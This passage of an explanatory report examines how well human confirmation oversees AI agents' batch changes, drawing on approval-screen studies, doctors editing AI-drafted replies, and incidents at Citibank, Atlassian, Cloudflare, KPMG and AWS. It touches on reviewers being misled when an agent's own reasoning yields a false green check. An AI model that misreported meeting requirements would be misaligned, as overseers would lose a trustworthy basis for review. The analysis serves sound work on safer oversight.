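The new display made people faster, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful effect on accuracy. Their published averages imply that participants identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident that they were right with the new display than with the old one, but the size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 11 misses with each display.

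The likely cause is that the researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green check mark. With the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which takes its statements from a trusted record, the volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than with the plain log. Neither study varied the accuracy of the summary to test whether accurate summaries help and inaccurate ones mislead, which the ledger's designers call a necessary next experiment. Still, the contrast supports having the server, not the agent, compute an impact summary.

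People can also carefully check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents at work. They tested the agents' work and read the results, but skipped the check that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. An engineer reviewing the 240 databases could make the same mistake by opening 20 rows, confirming that each one is set to 30 days, and never looking at the old values. A record that the engineer spent ten minutes on the draft would then be weak evidence of an adequate review.

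### Doctors with editable drafts

An editable draft should get more attention than a yes/no prompt, since the reviewer has to treat it as a text to work on. The best evidence comes from medicine, where some American hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor can edit each draft before sending it.

Biro and colleagues tested draft-and-confirm oversight in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with an error adequately, and that 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor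 sent at least one reply containing an error.

Thirty-five to 45 percent of 20 doctors is 7 to 9. If at least 13 left the error in each bad draft and at most 9 of them changed nothing, at least 4 edited the draft and still sent the error. They may have improved the greeting or shortened a paragraph. So for a company that uses drafts, a log full of edits doesn't show that anyone checked the substance.

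Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because there were only 18 messages. Automation bias fits better, and 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study was small, though, and the patients weren't real.

Doctors at work seem less trusting. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from the records of 75 health professionals in New York that they used only 19.4 percent of the drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. So people don't automatically accept what a machine drafts. But ignoring a poor draft is easier for a doctor, who can often write two sentences more quickly, than for an engineer, who would have to do the work on 240 databases by hand. Low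 use also doesn't show that doctors catch the errors in the drafts they do send.

### Three approvals at Citibank

If one reviewer misses 24 percent of bad changes, a company might add two more. If all three have the same miss rate and their mistakes are independent, only about 1.4 percent of bad changes would get past all of them.

A payment by Citibank in August 2020 shows how the calculation can fail. The bank handled a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders. It also sent them almost $900 million of its own money, roughly what Revlon still owed on the loan, which wasn't due until 2023. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan set out the events in his February 2021 decision.

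Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check the entries, and a third to give final approval. To pay the interest in the way they needed, the staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. According to the software's manual, this required filling in three fields. The staff filled in only one, and all three people believed that was enough.

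Each approver checked the entries against the same wrong idea of how the software worked, and the entries matched it. Their mistakes weren't independent, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection.

The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave the bank, so they continued. Citibank noticed the error the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed his ruling in September 2022.

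No AI was involved, but like an engineer confirming an agent's draft, the staff saw the settings and had to imagine the effect. A line reading "$900 million will go to outside lenders" would have contradicted their shared belief, and any one of them could have stopped the payment. A company that wants several reviewers should therefore give them different evidence. For the retention request, the engineer could check the new settings while someone from legal checks the list of backups the provider would delete.

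### Are the screens to blame?

Defenders of confirmation can reply that this evidence shows how people respond to bad confirmation screens. A person who sees a raw command, or a warning without an amount, has little information for judging the change. Researchers blamed an uninformative approval prompt in 31 of the 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

The ledger study supports the reply, since better screens cut wrong approvals from 55 percent to 24 percent. Users of Claude Code also reject more often when they have something meaningful to read. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans presented for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a mistake, because they may only want a different approach, but the high rate shows that users are evidently reading the plans.

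But the volunteers with the ledger still approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests, under conditions that favored them. They made only 12 decisions, every statement on the screen was true, and half of the requests were bad, so they had good reason to stay alert. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues carefully designed a display meant to be better, but their participants did not find more of the errors with it. The doctors could read each reply in full and change any word of it.

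Production data may be an easier case. A diff of database settings is shorter and more exact than a web search or a letter to a patient, and a line such as "365 → 30 days, 2,010 backups deleted" leaves less to interpret. None of these studies tested that. An experiment could settle most of the argument by giving working engineers realistic drafts over several weeks, with an occasional planted error, and comparing a bare command with a server's impact summary. Wu and colleagues list a version of this among their open questions, asking whether a preview of an action's effects leads to better decisions, "not only to more confidence".

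### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

European law already recognizes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet, because legislators postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that changes backup settings would usually fall outside both groups, though it could count as high-risk if it served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

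Knowing about problems with agents may not do much by itself to make people review actions closely. In the survey of developers, 70 percent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

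Article 14 goes further for one use, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people generally have to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important, but they wouldn't have been enough at Citibank, where each of the three people could have checked the payment alone and still made the same mistake.

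## How much can one person check in a large batch?

Most tests of reviewers gave people one request at a time. In a large batch, even a reviewer who can recognize every bad row may not read every row. With 240 databases, many engineers would check only some of them. The log will show that a person confirmed all 240 changes, regardless of how many rows the engineer read.

### What a random check can find

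Suppose the engineer opens 20 of the 240 databases at random and would recognize any of the six under legal hold. The chance that the first isn't one of the six is 234/240. If it isn't, the chance for the second is 233/239, and so on down to 215/221 for the twentieth. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives 0.59, so the engineer misses all six about 59 percent of the time.

The general formula, called the hypergeometric distribution, gives the chance that a random check includes exactly k wrong items:

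P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

- N is the size of the batch, here 240.
- K is the number of wrong items in it, here 6.
- n is the number of items the engineer checks.
- C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The formula divides the number of possible samples that contain exactly k wrong items by the total number of possible samples. Setting k to 0 gives the chance of missing every wrong item.

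| Databases checked | Time at 10 seconds each | Chance of seeing at least one of the six | Average number of the six seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 41% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 8 minutes | 76% | 1.25 |
| 94 | 16 minutes | 95% | 2.35 |
| 240 | 40 minutes | 100% | 6 |

The engineer would need to check 94 of the 240 databases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six on legal hold. That is enough if the first one prompts the engineer to ask for a list of all legal holds. If the engineer only removes the ones they see from the batch, they would need to check 238 databases for a 95 percent chance of finding all six.

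Rare errors are the hardest to find this way. The engineer would need only one check if all 240 databases were wrong, but 228 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a single wrong one.

Factories use random checks because a buyer can usually accept a few faulty bolts in a large delivery. A random check of 20 databases can show that most of a batch is probably fine, but it can't rule out a few serious mistakes. Even if 32 of the 240 databases were wrong, the engineer would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time.

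These figures also assume that the engineer recognizes every wrong item. With the best approval screen in the ledger study, volunteers refused about 76 percent of bad requests. If the engineer did equally well on each database independently, the chance of catching at least one of the six with 94 checks would fall from 95 percent to 88 percent. But an engineer who doesn't know what a legal hold is would probably miss all six.

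The software should choose the sample, because the first rows of a list aren't a random selection. In an alphabetical list, six databases whose names begin with "legal" would never appear among the first ten.

### When grouping works better

If the server has looked up the legal holds, the grouped confirmation screen shows all six databases in three lines, which is far better than 94 random checks.

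Grouping databases by hold can't reveal holds that nobody recorded. A random check is just as likely to include a database whether or not its hold was recorded, but it can easily miss a single database. For example, checking 20 at random from the 180 databases that lose no backups gives only an 11 percent chance of including the one whose customer was promised quick erasure.

It makes sense to group the changes first and then read those where a mistake would be permanent. Only 60 of the 240 databases would lose backups. The engineer can read all 60 in ten minutes, less time than the 94 random checks take, and be certain of seeing the six. A few random checks of the other 180 could catch a more widespread mistake, such as a selector that includes another team's databases.

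### Changing a few databases first

The software can also apply a confirmed batch in stages, for example to 1 database, then 10, then 50, and then the remaining 179. Between stages, it runs a health check, which automatically tests whether the changed databases still work. A stop rule, written in advance, defines which results end the rollout.

Staging the change catches failures that are fast and visible. If the new setting makes a database refuse connections, the problem appears in the first stage, when it affects one database instead of 240. Staging can also catch errors that an impact summary leaves out, because nobody has to predict them.

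Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software to a small part of a service first, advises that health checks compare the changed part with the unchanged part over the same period. In its example, a new version fails 20 percent of requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is then 1 percent, which is easy to miss. Comparing the same machines before and after a change is also risky, because something else may have changed in the meantime.

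The check also has to last long enough, because some faults appear only under heavy load and a trial at a quiet hour may not reveal them. Graphite, a company that makes code-review tools, cites Amazon's practice of waiting at least an hour after the first small stage and at least 12 hours after the first region. Amazon may also wait for a minimum number of requests in case traffic is light.

AWS lets customers apply the same operation to many resources in stages. According to AWS's *Control automations at scale*, the software starts with one resource, waits for it to finish, then runs the operation on two more. The number grows exponentially until it reaches a limit set by the customer. The customer also sets how many failures to allow. If the customer allows none, the first failure stops new runs, but runs already under way continue. For a related command, an older AWS reference page gives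 a default of 50 machines at once, so up to 49 others could still be running when the first one fails.

AWS's stop rule counts operations that fail, and the retention change wouldn't fail on any database. The provider would accept the number 30, the databases would keep answering queries, and the old backups would disappear. If the software applied the change in random order, the six databases would be at risk from the start:

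| Stage | Databases changed so far | Chance that at least one of the six has already lost backups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 database | 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 more | 11 | 25% |
| 50 more | 61 | 83% |
| The last 179 | 240 | 100% |

A developer could write a health check that counts backups before and after each stage. But a developer who had thought of backups could have put the deletions in the impact summary, where the engineer would see them before any backups were lost. Staging also requires a representative trial, which has to include databases of every kind. A trial on a database under legal hold destroys the backups that the hold is meant to protect.

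Still, staging can greatly reduce the damage from a visible failure. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automatic task that was meant to remove blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Because of a bug, it began removing all 4,306 prefixes of this type, not just the unwanted ones. It removed them gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 were offline and the other 75 percent were still online.

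Cloudflare staff were alerted partly by luck, because one of the company's own websites was among those that failed. A person, rather than a stop rule, ended the task. Cloudflare was still building automatic checks for such changes. By May 2026, it reported that it released most internal configuration changes gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback.

There is less evidence on how often staging prevents an incident altogether. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports the navigation app Waze's own estimate that trial releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That estimate concerns new software versions, whose faults are more likely to show up as errors than a wrong retention setting is.

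### Atlassian deletes 883 sites

In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira and the document program Confluence, accidentally deleted hundreds of customers' sites. A site holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses, along with their data and user accounts. Atlassian (2022) published a detailed review of the incident.

Atlassian wanted to remove an old app called Insight from the sites that had it installed, because Jira Service Management now included the same features. One team asked another to do the deletion but supplied a list of site identifiers instead of app identifiers. The deletion API accepted both kinds and deleted whatever each identifier referred to, without a warning.

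Several safeguards had failed to reveal the mistake. Colleagues reviewed which part of the API the script called and how, but not the identifiers. A test in the staging environment couldn't expose it because those identifiers didn't exist there. Engineers then ran the script on 30 production sites, and it removed only the app, as intended, because the identifiers for those sites came from before the misunderstanding and were correct.

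The full run began at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script had used a standard deletion process. A customer reported a problem after eight minutes. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. Atlassian didn't connect the reports to the script until 08:53, almost an hour after it had finished.

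The last customers got their sites back on 18 April. Atlassian had backups, but each of its data stores held many customers' data, so it couldn't restore a whole store without affecting customers whose sites were fine. It had tools for restoring a single site but not hundreds at once. The first method created a new site for each deleted one and involved about 70 steps, partly because each new site had new identifiers, and engineers had to replace the old ones throughout the data. This method would have taken three weeks. On the fifth day, engineers proposed reusing the old identifiers, which removed more than half the steps.

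Almost no data was lost in the end. But the script had also deleted customers' contact details, and most customers couldn't use the normal support form because they had no valid site address.

### What a confirmation screen could have shown

A batch confirmation screen that looked up each identifier would probably have exposed the error at once. It could have shown "Delete 883 customer sites, including all products and user accounts" when everyone expected to delete an app. Reviewers needed to see the type of resource, which the server had but the list of identifiers didn't show.

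A random check would also have worked well. Every item was wrong, so opening any one of the 883 would have revealed the error, provided the screen showed the site's name and type. If it showed only a raw identifier, a person could have checked all 883 without noticing the error.

The trial on 30 sites tested the script but not the list, because the 30 identifiers came from an earlier source. A staged trial should take its items from the same fixed target set that the reviewer confirmed, so that an error in the list can affect the trial. The health check would also have had to test whether the rest of the site still worked. A check only for Insight's removal would have passed, because deleting a site also deletes its apps.

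TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian's technology chief as saying that the script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, and that staff used the wrong mode as well as the wrong list. The deletion might have been easier to reverse if the script had only marked the data. A warning that the deletion "cannot be undone" would have given staff another reason to stop.

### Would typing the number help?

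People have proposed several extra safeguards for large batches. One is to make the reviewer type the number of resources before the change can go ahead. Four incidents suggest when a count is useful:

| Incident | What staff meant to change | What the software selected | Would the count have looked wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2017 | A small number of servers | A larger number | Probably |
| KPMG, 2020 | One user | 145,000 users | Yes |
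| Atlassian, 2022 | 883 apps | 883 sites | No |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | Prefixes awaiting removal | All 4,306 prefixes | Yes |

The retention problem occurred in practice at KPMG, an accounting firm that deleted old personal chats in Microsoft Teams under a retention policy. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *When a Teams Retention Policy Goes Bad and Data Disappears* (2020), an administrator meant to remove one user from a policy but applied it to everyone instead. That reconstruction comes from outside the company. University of Oxford's *Teams Cautionary Tale* also describes a policy applied globally instead of individually, and reports that the chats could not be recovered. A screen showing that the change would affect 145,000 users would have been hard to overlook.

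The Cloudflare bug is a version of a mistake that Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, says he has seen repeatedly, in which a query loses its condition and matches everything. Cloudflare's query included the condition but gave it no value, so the server ignored it. The result was much the same, and a count of the matching records would reveal either mistake.

In the Atlassian case, the count would have matched what staff expected, assuming one app per site. It would also be right for the retention request, because the engineer wants to change all 240 databases.

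These incidents support showing the count, but they aren't evidence that making the reviewer type it helps. A reviewer can copy a number from the screen without thinking, so Aza Raskin's objection to typed confirmations applies. It would be better to ask reviewers how many resources they expect before they see the result. Software that found 145,000 could then have stopped an administrator who had entered 1. The number has to come from the person, because an agent could fill in whatever the server had found.

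### A second reviewer

Office 365 for IT Pros suggests having a qualified person check a retention change before it takes effect. This seems sensible, since the second person may know about a legal hold or understand the software better. But at Atlassian, colleagues reviewed the script without checking the identifiers, and Citibank's three approvers all misunderstood the bank's payment software in the same way.

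Adding reviewers doesn't solve the arithmetic problem either, unless they divide the work well. If two reviewers each check a different random set of 20 databases, they will miss all six about 33 percent of the time. If they split the whole list, each needs 20 minutes, and only one person reads each row. Giving each reviewer a different question to answer would help more. At Atlassian, one person could have reviewed the script while another looked up the identifiers and confirmed that each belonged to an Insight app.

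### Limits on size and speed

A cap on the number of resources in a batch limits the damage one wrong click can do, but it doesn't necessarily make the batch easier to check. With a cap of 20, the retention request becomes 12 confirmations, and the engineer still has to read 240 rows. The six databases may also end up on different screens, where they are harder to notice as a group, and the repeated prompts may make the engineer less attentive.

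Reading time depends more on how many different kinds of change a batch contains than on its size. It would therefore make more sense to cap the number of kinds shown on a screen, with a separate limit on the total harm the batch could do.

Limits on harm have better support from real incidents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes how an employee entered one input incorrectly and removed too many servers from S3, a storage service that many websites depend on. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity. The second rule protects the service from a mistyped number even if nobody notices the mistake.

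A speed limit gives people time to notice a mistake. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute. At one a minute, it would have deleted about eight by the time the first customer complained, although the whole run would have taken nearly 15 hours. That delay is often acceptable for routine maintenance. Cloudflare's outage is the most direct evidence for slower changes, since three quarters of the prefixes were still online when the engineer stopped the task. A speed limit wouldn't have helped with the retention request, because customers don't complain about missing backups they never open.

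### Confirming permanent changes separately

The software can also split a batch into reversible and irreversible changes and require a separate confirmation for each group. For the retention request, approving the 180 harmless changes then couldn't destroy backups on the other 60 databases.

The case for confirming permanent changes separately from reversible ones is strong, but the evidence is indirect. The ledger study supports giving reviewers more facts, and the Atlassian script shows how easily staff can confuse a reversible deletion with a permanent one. Neither compares separate and combined confirmations. Separating them also depends on the server being able to identify which changes are permanent.

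Atlassian chose mainly to make deletion less dangerous. In August 2022, it said it had reduced the number of services allowed to delete sites. That November, it announced a planned 14-day delay, during which a site would be suspended but an administrator could still ask for it back. Users can't open a suspended site, so they are likely to notice a mistaken deletion well before the 14 days are over.
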